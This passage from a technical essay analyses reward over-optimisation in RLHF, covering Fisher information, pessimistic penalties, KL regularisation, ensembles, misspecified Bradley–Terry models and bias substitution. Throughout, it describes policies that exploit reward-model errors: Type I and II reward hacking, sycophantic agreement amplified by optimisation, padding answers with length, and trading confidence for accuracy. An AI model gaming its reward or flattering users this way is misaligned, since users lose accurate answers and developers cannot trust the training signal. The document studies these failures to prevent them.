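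Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a different penalty in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They imagine an adversary who chooses a new distribution of plausible rewards to minimise the expected reward plus τ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. If the original is Gaussian, the resulting worst-case reward is the mean minus 1/(2τ) times the variance. (The adversary's coefficient could differ from the policy's KL coefficient, but they set both to τ for simplicity.) With τ = 1 and the whole gain treated as one uncertain reward, this penalty is 6.3 for the harmful shift and 0.01 for the shift in accuracy alone, compared with 8.7 and 0.35 for the ellipsoid. A variance penalty is close to zero for small uncertainties and grows faster than the ellipsoid's penalty once they are large.

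Hahami and colleagues also show that a Bayesian who starts by assuming that the probability of a response being optimal rises exponentially with its reward arrives at a bonus of the same size instead of a penalty, so pessimism doesn't follow from uncertainty alone. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the choice between optimism and pessimism depends on whether the learner can collect more data. Optimism leads a learner that can do so to try uncertain actions and learn about them, but without new data it leads to confident choices of actions with little support. The drawback of pessimism is that the policy also avoids uncertain actions that would have been good.

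### What pessimism guarantees

Let G(π) be the true gain of a policy π over the reference policy and L(π) its worst-case gain, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises L. Provided the ellipsoid contains the true weights, every other policy π, with shift u, satisfies

G(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) ≥ L(π) ≥ G(π) − 2κ√(uᵀF⁻¹u).

The first inequality holds because the worst-case gain is never greater than the true gain, and the second holds because π̂ maximises L. The third holds because the fitted gain of π is at most one penalty below its true gain, and L subtracts a second penalty.

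The last expression contains the uncertainty of π, the policy used for comparison, and not that of π̂. So the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as any policy whose shift is well tested by the comparisons. If π is the reference policy, its shift is zero, and the pessimistic policy is at least as good as the reference. A policy that only maximises the fitted reward has a weaker guarantee, because its shortfall can include κ times its own uncertainty, which can be very large because the maximisation does not limit it.

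Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee of this form for reward models with a linear head. Because their ellipsoid uses the unweighted coverage matrix, the penalty must allow for the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). If reward differences can reach 6, this enlarges the penalty by a factor of about 400 in every direction, including those that close comparisons have tested well. They also proved that no method can improve on the pessimistic method by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage. But for reward models that aren't linear in their parameters, their bound on the weights contains a term that doesn't shrink to zero as the data grow, and they leave that problem open.

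The same paper gives a small example in which the ordinary maximum-likelihood policy fails. There are four possible responses, and two features matter.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, which differ only in the second feature. The other is between B and C, which differ only in the first. B is worse than C by 1, but under the Bradley–Terry model people prefer B 27 per cent of the time. When they do, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive and the policy chooses A or B, either of which is worse than D by at least 1. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27, and further comparisons of A with B do not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues prove a looser bound of 0.1.

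A pessimistic policy avoids the mistake. One comparison supplies at most 0.25 units of information about the first feature's weight, so the standard deviation of that weight is at least 2 however large n becomes. The penalty for choosing A or B instead of C stays large while the penalty for choosing D shrinks, so with enough data the policy chooses D.

A real dataset could have the same imbalance, with 100,000 pairs that test tone and formatting and a single pair in which one response cites an invented source.

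### Two kinds of damage from sparse data

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) construct similar examples for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). They define Type I reward hacking as the case where a bad response with little data looks good by chance and the policy learns to produce it, and Type II as the case where a good response with little data looks bad and the policy stops producing it.

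Their example of Type I has three responses. The first has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0. The initial policy chooses among them uniformly, and training can make one response at most e (about 2.7) times as likely as another. Each of N comparisons pairs the first response with the third with probability 1/N, and otherwise with the second. The chance of exactly one comparison with the third is at least 37 per cent, and the third response wins it 27 per cent of the time, so about one dataset in ten contains a single misleading label and no other evidence about the third response. On such a dataset, DPO makes the third response as likely as the first, so the policy's average true reward is 0.42 when 0.58 was achievable. The failure does not become rarer as N grows, because the expected number of comparisons with the third response is always one.

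In this example, a limit on KL divergence tight enough to exclude the hacked policy would also exclude the best one, because the divergence is 0.08 nats for the hacked policy and 0.12 nats for the best.

For Type II, Rashidinejad and Tian make the third response the only good one and start from a policy that already favours it and has an average reward of 0.58. The third response again appears in one comparison and loses it. DPO returns to the uniform policy, so training lowers the average reward to 0.33.

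Whether pessimism prevents this depends on what the uncertainty penalty applies to. Subtracting a penalty from each response's own score would lower the third response's score even further. A penalty on shifts from the initial policy, such as uᵀF⁻¹u, would discourage abandoning the third response, because that shift is uncertain too. Rashidinejad and Tian note that conventional pessimistic methods don't account for an initial policy. Their remedy combines a robust reward objective with a rule that gradually revises labels that there is reason to distrust, and it beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat responses. That result is weak evidence about sparse data in particular, because the method also weights responses by the inverse of their length.

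These examples seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy is a practical form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data. But Rashidinejad and Tian do not assume that the compared responses came from the initial policy, an assumption that matters a great deal.

### When the KL penalty already does the work

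The following calculation is original here and does not come from a published paper. For a given prompt, suppose the features of the reference policy's responses are Gaussian with covariance S, and reward is linear in them. The optimal policy multiplies the reference density by exp(θ̂ᵀφ/τ) and rescales. Completing the square in the exponent gives another Gaussian with the same covariance, whose mean has moved by

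u = Sθ̂/τ.

The proxy gain is θ̂ᵀSθ̂/τ and the true gain is θ*ᵀSθ̂/τ, so the policy overestimates its gain by eᵀSθ̂/τ. The error e averages zero over datasets and has covariance F⁻¹, and therefore

expected overestimate = tr(SF⁻¹)/τ,

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Now suppose that the two responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy for the same prompt. Their difference features have covariance 2S. If the reward differences are small, p(1 − p) is close to a quarter, and n comparisons give

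F ≈ n × ¼ × 2S = nS/2.

The product SF⁻¹ is then 2/n times the identity matrix. Every direction contributes 2/(nτ) to the expected overestimate, whatever its eigenvalue.

Suppose one feature varies a tenth as much as another among the reference policy's responses. The comparisons then give a hundredth as much information about its weight, so the variance of the error in that weight is a hundred times larger. But the KL term also penalises a given shift in that feature more heavily, so for the same fitted weight the policy moves only a hundredth as far, which cancels the larger error variance.

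The uncertainty in the predicted gain is also the same for every shift with the same KL divergence. The new policy's divergence is D = ½uᵀS⁻¹u, so uᵀF⁻¹u equals 4D/n and the standard deviation of the predicted gain is 2√(D/n). Under these conditions the KL penalty is a pessimistic penalty. Also subtracting the variance divided by 2τ, as Hahami and colleagues propose, would raise the KL coefficient from τ to τ + 2/(nτ). With 10,000 comparisons and τ = 0.1, the coefficient would rise to 0.102.

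The true gain can also be written in terms of the divergence:

true gain = ρσ√(2D),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy and ρ is the correlation there between the fitted and true rewards. With 4,096 features, 20,000 comparisons and σ = 1, ρ is about 0.8. The policy gets roughly 80 per cent of the greatest gain possible at that divergence, and continues to do so as optimisation proceeds. In a model where the true rewards of different responses are independent and Gaussian, Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can gain more than σ√(2D), which is the same formula with ρ = 1.

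So the true gain is linear in the square root of the divergence, unlike the curves of Gao and colleagues, which peak and then fall. This doesn't depend on the cancellation, because lowering τ moves the policy further along the same direction, Sθ̂, whatever F is. Poor information can reduce ρ or even make it negative, in which case the true reward falls from the start, but it can't make the true reward rise and then fall. In the accuracy and length example, with reference standard deviations of 1 and 2, the true gain is 0.2/τ and the proxy gain is 1.64/τ. Optimisation is then very inefficient and the proxy overstates the gain about eightfold, but the true reward still rises as τ falls.

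This is a serious difficulty for the simplest version of the view. Chance errors in the weights explain why the proxy overstates the gain, but not why the true reward eventually declines. The decline requires something else to change as optimisation proceeds.

### What upsets the balance

The comparisons may come from somewhere other than the reference policy, or developers may filter them. Matching the responses in each pair for length, as in the running example, reduces the information about length without making it harder for the policy to write longer answers. In that example, tr(SF⁻¹) is 1/200 + 4/2, or about 2.0, and nearly all of it comes from length. If the pairs had been independent draws from the reference policy, with p(1 − p) still at 0.2, the trace would have been 0.005. Matching therefore multiplies the expected overestimate by about 400. Pairs written by other models can have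 the same effect if those models vary less than the policy does in some respect that matters.

Some features run out of room. Suppose accuracy can take only the values −1 and 1, equally often under the reference policy, while length remains Gaussian. Its variance is the same as before, but now a response can't be more than fully accurate. With fitted weights of 1 and 0.4 and true weights of 1 and −0.5, the true gain becomes

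tanh(1/τ) − 0.8/τ.

As τ falls, this rises to a small peak of 0.06 at τ ≈ 2.1 and then declines, turning negative below about 1.1. Early in optimisation, the gain from accuracy grows faster than the harm from length. Once the policy has gained most of the available accuracy, length continues to grow. Capping one feature was the only change needed for a chance error in a poorly determined weight to produce the familiar rise and fall.

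Rewards can also bend. Let x be a feature that is Gaussian with variance 1 under the reference policy, and let the true reward be ax − cx², with c so small that the fitted model treats it as zero. After a shift of size √(2D), the true gain is

a√(2D) − 2cD,

which is exactly the form of the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. By the small-margin formula, n comparisons determine the weight on x² with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 1,000 that is 0.03, so a value of c this size could easily escape notice. If a is 0.5 and c is 0.03, the true reward peaks at a divergence of about 35 nats. What makes the error harmful is the distance the policy travels. The comparisons actually contain twice as much information about the weight on x² as about the weight on x, but the policy's average x² grows in proportion to D while its average x grows only with the square root.

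Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyse this problem for a small neural network. The inputs are Gaussian, the true reward is a non-linear function of one hidden direction, and the network must learn that direction from noisy numerical rewards. A small average error under the reference policy does not by itself guarantee a good optimised policy, because exponential tilting magnifies mild errors wherever reward is high. Their bounds yield a range of acceptable penalties, in which the benefit of optimising harder outweighs the growing harm from error. The range narrows if the training weights come from an imperfect proxy reward, as they would in practice. They use numerical labels rather than comparisons, but the loss of control at low τ comes from the tilting, which is the same in both cases.

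A weak KL penalty can let a policy exploit errors in the fitted rewards even when the data come from the reference policy. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, gives an example with one common action, which succeeds three times in four, and a very large number of rare actions, which succeed half the time. The reference policy chooses the common action half the time and spreads its other choices evenly over the rare ones, so each rare action appears in the data about once, if at all. Some rare actions succeed in their only trial, which gives them a fitted success rate of 100 per cent. When the penalty is weak enough, a policy optimised for the fitted rewards puts at least half its probability on these actions. Liu proves that this policy loses a constant fraction of the achievable reward, while the loss of a pessimistic policy tends to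 zero as the data grow.

The Gaussian calculation doesn't capture this because its policy averages over many small errors, whereas the policy in Liu's example can pick out individual actions with extreme errors. If a success is worth 1 and τ is 0.05, overestimating a rare action by 0.25 relative to the common action multiplies the ratio of its probability to the common action's by e⁵, or about 150, which more than offsets its rarity.

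Published theory supports doing without pessimism when the KL penalty is stronger. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises earlier results in which policies that trust the fitted reward learn quickly from data that cover the reference policy. For a target error of ε, the amount of data they need grows in proportion to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for slower methods. But it also grows exponentially with the range of the reward divided by τ. For a range of 6, a factor of e^(6/τ) would be about 400 at τ = 1 and about 10²⁶ at τ = 0.1, which would make the guarantee useless. In a simulation by Liu with a strong penalty and good coverage, the estimator without pessimism lost less than both of the pessimistic ones. Pessimism can therefore make results worse, and it may bring no benefit where the KL penalty already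 limits over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues consider the case where reward models can't generalise at all. In their model, each response has its own independent reward, so a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it, and the expected reward of every other response is the average. If a fraction q of all responses suits a given prompt, then with M comparisons the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2qM)), however far the policy moves. With q at one in a thousand and 300,000 comparisons, this limit equals the gain available at a divergence of 6.4 nats, and moving further can't raise the limit. They recommend setting the allowed divergence close to log(qM). Their theorem predicts a ceiling on gold reward, so it fits experiments where gold reward levels off better than those where gold reward falls.

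### Movement relative to information

A small eigenvalue of F is a poor guide to where a policy will exploit errors in the reward model. When the pairs are independent draws from the reference policy, F is proportional to S, so the policy has the least freedom to move in the directions with the least information. If the fitted weights are equal across directions, the policy moves furthest where F is largest. Most of its drift would then lie in well-determined directions, but this would not count against the view that policies exploit chance errors.

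A better measure compares the policy's ability to move with the information the comparisons provide. For a direction v in weight space, it is the ratio

vᵀSv / vᵀFv.

The directions that rank highest are the leading solutions of the generalised eigenvalue problem

Sv = rFv,

and each value of r, divided by τ, is the contribution of its direction to the expected overestimate. Together the values of r add up to tr(SF⁻¹). For independent pairs with small margins they all equal 2/n, which provides a baseline. In the running example, where p(1 − p) was 0.2, the baseline is 0.0025. The ratio for accuracy is 0.005, or twice the baseline, and the ratio for length is 2, or 800 times the baseline.

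Unlike the eigenvalues of F, the values of r do not depend on the features' scale, because rescaling a feature changes its variance and its information by the same factor. The values of r also stay the same under any other invertible linear change of features. S should be the covariance among responses to the same prompt, because a policy cannot exploit variation between prompts.

Liu uses a coverage coefficient that divides the optimal policy's probability of taking each action by that action's share of the data, then sums the ratios. This equals n tr(SF⁻¹) in the special case where each action has its own feature, the learner observes numerical rewards with unit noise, and S is computed from the optimal policy's actions without subtracting the mean.

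After training, a researcher can measure the policy's shift u for each prompt instead of predicting it with the Gaussian formula, and replace S with the average of uuᵀ. This average accounts for features that have reached their limits, and for squared features if the model includes them. For a single shift, the largest possible value of (vᵀu)²/(vᵀFv) is uᵀF⁻¹u, the variance of the shift's predicted gain.

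Regularisation complicates the ranking of directions where information is lowest. In a direction with information f, a ridge penalty of strength λ multiplies the fitted weight by f/(f + λ), and the noise in the weight has variance f/(f + λ)². This variance is zero when f is zero, greatest when f equals λ, and close to 1/f when f is much larger than λ. If no comparison tests a feature, ridge regression gives it no weight, so optimising the policy against the reward model does not favour that feature. The most exploitable errors should then lie in directions with a little information, enough for noise to affect the weight but too little to estimate it accurately. If the true weights are distributed as the ridge penalty assumes, shrinkage exactly offsets the bias from selecting the highest predicted reward, and the expected overestimate is zero.

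An untested feature can still cause harm as a side effect. The shift is Sθ̂/τ, so a policy optimised to use more bullet points will also write longer answers if bullet points and length are positively correlated in the reference policy's responses. If no comparison varied length, its fitted weight is zero, and the proxy reward does not penalise the extra length however much people dislike it.

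## The view that optimisation exploits errors the comparisons support

Reversing every label in a dataset leaves F unchanged, because F measures how precisely the comparisons determine a weight, not whether the weight is right. Some researchers think over-optimisation comes mainly from errors that the comparisons support. On this view, raters have systematic tastes that differ from what developers want, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. The reward model learns those tastes accurately, and the policy exploits them. More comparisons by the same raters then increase the information and entrench the error.

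### Precise estimates of the wrong weight

In the running example, 1,000 pairs differed by 1 in accuracy but only 0.1 in length, and the length weight came out at 0.4 by chance when it should have been −0.5. Suppose instead that the pairs differ by 1 in both features, and that raters actually choose as if length were worth 0.4. The developers want concise answers, so the right weight for them is still −0.5. The policy makes the same shift as before, 2 in accuracy and 5 in length, which raises the proxy reward by 4.0 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

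| Comparisons | Standard deviation of length weight | Standard deviation of gain | Worst-case gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 3.7 | −0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 3.9 | −0.5 |

With 1,000 comparisons, the length weight is wrong by about 12 standard deviations. A pessimistic penalty built from F would be too small to prevent the harmful shift, and it would shrink further as the data grew.

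The comparisons could not reveal the problem, because the Bradley–Terry model describes these raters perfectly. Xing proves that this is true of any bias that attaches to individual responses. If each response has a true reward R and an extra appeal b, perhaps because its format is familiar, and raters attend equally to every pair, the fitted reward is βR + b, where β is their level of attention. The model fits every choice probability exactly but still ranks two responses wrongly whenever the difference in b outweighs an opposing difference in βR.

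Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace one such bias from the raters to the policy. They prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with exp(r/τ) among the reference policy's responses. When optimisation is weak, agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if and only if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20 per cent of the time, and agreement adds 0.5 to the reward but makes no other difference. The optimal policy then agrees 29 per cent of the time at τ = 1 and 97 per cent at τ = 0.1, so raters with a mild preference for agreement can produce a policy that almost always agrees.

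Shapira and colleagues expect little amplification where the reference policy almost never agrees. A weak enough penalty can still produce a large increase, with a rate of one in 1,000 rising to 13 per cent at τ = 0.1. Under strong optimisation, agreement can also increase when agreeing responses have a lower average reward, because a few of them may have extremely high rewards. In their experiments, reward gaps often favoured agreement and predicted which way behaviour drifted.

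### The closest wrong model

So far the model has been able to reproduce people's choices. Under misspecification it can't, whatever its weights. Let q be the actual probability that people choose response A in a given pair, and p the probability under the model. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows that the expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. Maximum likelihood therefore converges on the weights that minimise the average of

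q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

over the compared pairs. These "pseudo-true" weights give the closest model available, which may be a poor one.

Misspecification also breaks the equality between the variance of the score and the curvature of the log-likelihood. For one comparison with difference features d, the curvature of a linear head is still p(1 − p)ddᵀ. But the average of (c − p)², where c is the outcome, is now

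p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p).

If V is the sum of these terms, each multiplied by ddᵀ, the covariance of the fitted weights is F⁻¹VF⁻¹ instead of F⁻¹. This is the same sandwich formula that corrects for duplicated comparisons. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) uses the formula's matrix form for choice models in which a neural network approximates the likelihood.

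The correction disappears when p is 1/2, however wrong the model is. If people choose A nine times in ten where the model predicts an even split, the pair still adds 0.25 ddᵀ to both F and V.

A small example shows how much the sandwich can miss. Raters compare a plain answer with a longer version. They prefer the longer version 75 per cent of the time if it is one unit longer and 50 per cent if it is three units longer. The true rewards are therefore 0 for the plain answer, 1.10 for one extra unit and 0 for three. The reward model is linear in length, so its single weight cannot fit all three rewards.

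| 1,000 comparisons | Fitted weight | Standard deviation | Predicted gain from three units | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All one unit apart | 1.10 | 0.07 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Half one unit apart, half three | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All three units apart | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

For the mixed dataset, F⁻¹ gives a standard deviation of 0.0286 and the sandwich estimator gives 0.0291. Both imply that the weight is very close to 0.10, although the true value of adding one unit of length is 1.10. If all the pairs are one unit apart, the model fits its own data perfectly, so V equals F and the two estimates are the same. A policy trained on that reward will keep lengthening its answers, and the true reward will rise and then fall.

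Statisticians have argued about this limitation for years. *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"* (2009) warns that the sandwich estimator "ignores bias, which may be appreciable", and that the parameters of a seriously wrong model probably mean little. *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix* (King and Roberts, 2015) argues that when sandwich standard errors differ noticeably from the usual ones, it is very optimistic to assume that the misspecification has biased nothing else. But the two can also nearly agree when the bias is large, as they do in the example.

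### A reward that depends on which responses people compare

The fitted weight in the table ranges from 0 to 1.10, although the raters' preferences stay the same. The same effect occurs in ordinary regression, where the parameters of a wrong model depend on the distribution of the explanatory variables (*Models as Approximations I*, 2014). *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines misspecification as this dependence.

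Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove the corresponding result for Bradley–Terry rewards. They assume unlimited data, a separate reward for each response, and pairs in which both responses come from the same policy π. The best-fitting rewards then reproduce each response's average win rate against responses from π, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular response.

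Suppose the model has the wrong probability for one pair, y against y′, and π starts producing y′ more often. The change in y's actual average win rate depends on how often y really beats y′, while the change in the model's prediction depends on its incorrect probability. The two no longer match, so a new fit must give different rewards. Therefore, if no Bradley–Terry reward captures people's preferences, the best one depends on which responses were sampled.

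One of Xing's examples shows that this can reverse a ranking. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but raters notice B's advantage over C much more readily than either of A's advantages. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest fitted reward because it has the highest average win rate. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the fitted difference between A and B has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the fit ranks the worse response first with apparent certainty.

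If C appears half as often as A and B, the A–B pairs become twice as common as the others, and the fitted rewards change to 1.09 for A and 1.00 for B, which is the correct order. Optimisation also changes the mix of responses, because the policy soon stops producing anything as bad as C. After that, only the difference between A and B matters, but the reward model still ranks them in the wrong order it learned when C was common.

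Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward with a preference model that takes both responses as input, which removes most of this dependence on sampling. Such a model would predict the raters' choices correctly for all three pairs, but it would still have learned the choices they made rather than those they would have made after careful thought.

Xing's attention model describes that gap. In the model, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where η is a default tendency, β is attention and Δ is the reward difference on full consideration. Even unlimited labels determine only this sum. If 60 per cent of raters choose A over B, the log-odds are 0.4, and three explanations have the same likelihood. A might be better by 0.4, with full attention and no default. It might be better by 4, with a tenth of full attention and no default. It might also be worse by 1, with full attention and a default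 of 1.4 in its favour.

Xing also proves that comparing more responses does not solve the problem, because for any assignment of true rewards there are defaults that reproduce all the data. A standard reward model sets η to 0 and β to 1, so its F contains no direction for the quantities that the comparisons can't separate.

It is unclear how much of this matters in practice. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing examined, the best single reward lost only about 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for sampling noise. The loss was largest for coding prompts, where quality takes more effort to judge. But this loss measures only how far any single reward fails to fit the votes, so it would not include a bias that fits the Bradley–Terry model, such as the raters' preference for length in the first example.

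### Errors that independently trained reward models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google looked directly for shared errors in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually consistent summaries of news articles.

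The models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On Reddit summaries, the largest models had a mean accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Averaging the scores of five models improved best-of-n selection on that task. Summaries chosen by a single model beat the unoptimised policy's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for five models that shared a pretraining run and 90 per cent for five from different runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons.

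Eisenstein and colleagues then identified five ways in which policies changed drastically during reinforcement learning, and found that averaging prevented none of them:

- The assistant put about half its answers in list form, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied about twice as much text from the original post.
- News summaries became shorter.
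- News summaries left out numbers.

These changes do not all support the same explanation. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so the comparisons supported both, and optimisation exaggerated them. Lists, however, were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, yet every reward model in the ensemble rewarded them. The models may share this tendency from pretraining, or lists may correlate with something raters did like. The news summaries are weaker evidence about comparisons because their reward models learned from labels on individual examples.

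Eisenstein and colleagues found more over-optimisation when they replaced the larger reward model as judge with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data. This further suggests that the larger model, trained on the same comparisons, had learned some of the same errors as the reward model being optimised.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why averaging has this limitation. They assume that the reward models are independent draws from some training process and that rewards are bounded. The true reward of a policy optimised for the average of n models then converges, at a rate of 1/√n, to that of a policy optimised for the process's mean reward. If that mean is biased, adding more models does not remove the bias. They proved this result but did not test ensembles experimentally.

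The same applies to F⁻¹, which measures how far fitted weights scatter around their average when the data vary. If that average is wrong, neither F⁻¹ nor the spread of an ensemble includes the error. A weak KL penalty magnifies an error that all the reward models share just as it magnifies any other.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers who know about a bias can subtract it from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that this often replaces one bias with another. They classify the outcome of correcting an unwanted feature by how the true reward changes and whether another unwanted feature shifts in the optimised policy.

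| True reward | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A correction can also fall into different cells depending on the dataset that developers used to estimate the bias.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed evaluation dataset can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it is computed using the true reward. They hold the dataset, the reward model and the correction fixed, and construct four reference policies that each lead to a different one of these outcomes.

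In the Gaussian case, the optimised policy's shift is u = Sθ̂/τ, so it depends on both the weights θ̂ and S, the covariance of features among the reference policy's responses. An evaluation dataset can reveal θ̂ but not S. Suppose length and expressed confidence each have variance 1 and a covariance of −0.5, because shorter answers sound more certain. With τ = 0.5, lowering the length weight by 0.4 while keeping the confidence weight fixed reduces the shift in length by 0.8 and increases the shift in confidence by 0.4.

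They also prove that measurements on the optimised policies do distinguish the outcomes. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, and it requires developers to know the true reward and to list the unwanted features in advance.

To test for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, and ran each setting with four random seeds. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8:

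- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens.
- The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent.
- The probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. It is less certain that the policy was exploiting a reward for confidence, because shorter answers may also lower factual accuracy by giving a model less room to reason.

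Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined published corrections. One correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to different prompts. Within prompts, it left all four of the strongest reward models with a negative correlation, which for three of them was larger in magnitude than the original. A policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation was the one to check. They surveyed 30 published works on mitigation, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias instead of moving it.

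These results support the view that over-optimisation can persist after a known error is removed. They don't show that the comparisons had determined the weight on confidence precisely, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't compute the Fisher information.

### When bias and low information coincide

A defender of the low-information view can reply that many apparent biases are failures to separate two features. In the linear model of length, for example, F implied a standard deviation of only 0.07 for the weight of 1.10 when every pair was one unit apart. If the model also includes squared length, both features change by 1 between the plain answer and the version one unit longer, so the comparisons determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of 1.10 and 0 fit perfectly, and so do the correct weights of 1.65 and −0.55. F is zero in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the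 other by the same amount, which is where the harmful error lies. The smaller model had only one weight and so no such direction, which is why its F could not show the problem.

The same thing can happen with two features that people would naturally name. Suppose raters care about thoroughness and not about length, so the true weights are 1 and 0. Thorough answers tend to be long, and across 1,000 pairs the differences in thoroughness and length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98. With p(1 − p) at about 0.2,

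F = 200 × [[1, 0.98], [0.98, 1]].

The Fisher information matrix has an eigenvalue of 396 in the direction where both features increase together and 4 in the direction where one increases as the other decreases. The sum of the fitted weights therefore has a standard deviation of 0.07, while their difference has a standard deviation of 0.71. Fitted weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would not be surprising, because their sum is correct and their difference is off by only 1.1 standard deviations.

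| Policy shift | Proxy gain | True gain | Standard deviation of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 in thoroughness and 2.5 in length | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.18 |
| 5 in length only | 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

While the two features vary together, the reward model is accurate and F correctly shows little uncertainty. If the policy learns to add length without substance, the reward model becomes inaccurate and the uncertainty is ten times as large.

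A researcher who looked only at length would reach the opposite conclusion. Longer answers win most of their comparisons, and a model with length as its only feature would give length a weight of about 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The comparisons would seem to strongly support a bias towards length, though the raters have no such bias.

Some of the evidence for shared errors is compatible with this reply. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models which agreed on the original comparisons agreed less as reinforcement learning proceeded, especially when the KL penalty was weak. This would happen if the policy were separating features that were correlated in the data. Lamparth and colleagues found such correlations in 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were on average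 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length could also favour flattery.

The reply fails if raters themselves use length as a sign of thoroughness. Their choices might then follow weights of 0.6 on thoroughness and 0.4 on length exactly, and the same 1,000 pairs would produce the same F. Another 1,000 pairs, matched for thoroughness but one unit apart in length, would separate the two cases by cutting the standard deviation of the length weight from 0.36 to 0.06. If raters chose long and short answers equally often, the weight would fall towards zero. If they still preferred the longer ones, it would stay near 0.4, and the extra information would make this mistaken weight look more certain.

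## The view that the computed matrix misjudges what a neural reward model does not know

Developers can compute F exactly for a reward model with a few fixed features. Nobody does this for a network with billions of trainable parameters, where F also has many small eigenvalues. The matrix that researchers compute instead may therefore be a poor measure of the network's uncertainty. If so, an experiment that found no link between low information and over-optimisation might only reflect a fault in the matrix, and one that found a link might have measured something else.

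### Rescaling the parameters

Changing the units of length changes the information about the weight on length but not the uncertainty of a predicted gain, and the same change can happen inside a network. If a hidden unit computes length and is linear or uses ReLU activation, multiplying its incoming weights by 20 and dividing its outgoing weight by 20 leaves every reward unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses rescalings like this to show that any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent with arbitrarily large curvature. The running example can be restated with the outgoing weights for accuracy and length as the two parameters, keeping the same comparisons and policy shift.

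| | Original network | Length unit multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about accuracy weight | 200 | 200 |
| Information about length weight | 2 | 800 |
| Policy shift in accuracy and length units | 2 and 5 | 2 and 100 |
| Variance of predicted gain | 4/200 + 25/2 = 12.52 | 4/200 + 10,000/800 = 12.52 |

Length is now the better determined of the two directions, although the networks are the same function. The variance of the gain survives any invertible linear change of parameters. If A is the matrix of the change, a gradient g becomes Aᵀg and F becomes AᵀFA, so

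(Aᵀg)ᵀ(AᵀFA)⁻¹(Aᵀg) = gᵀF⁻¹g.

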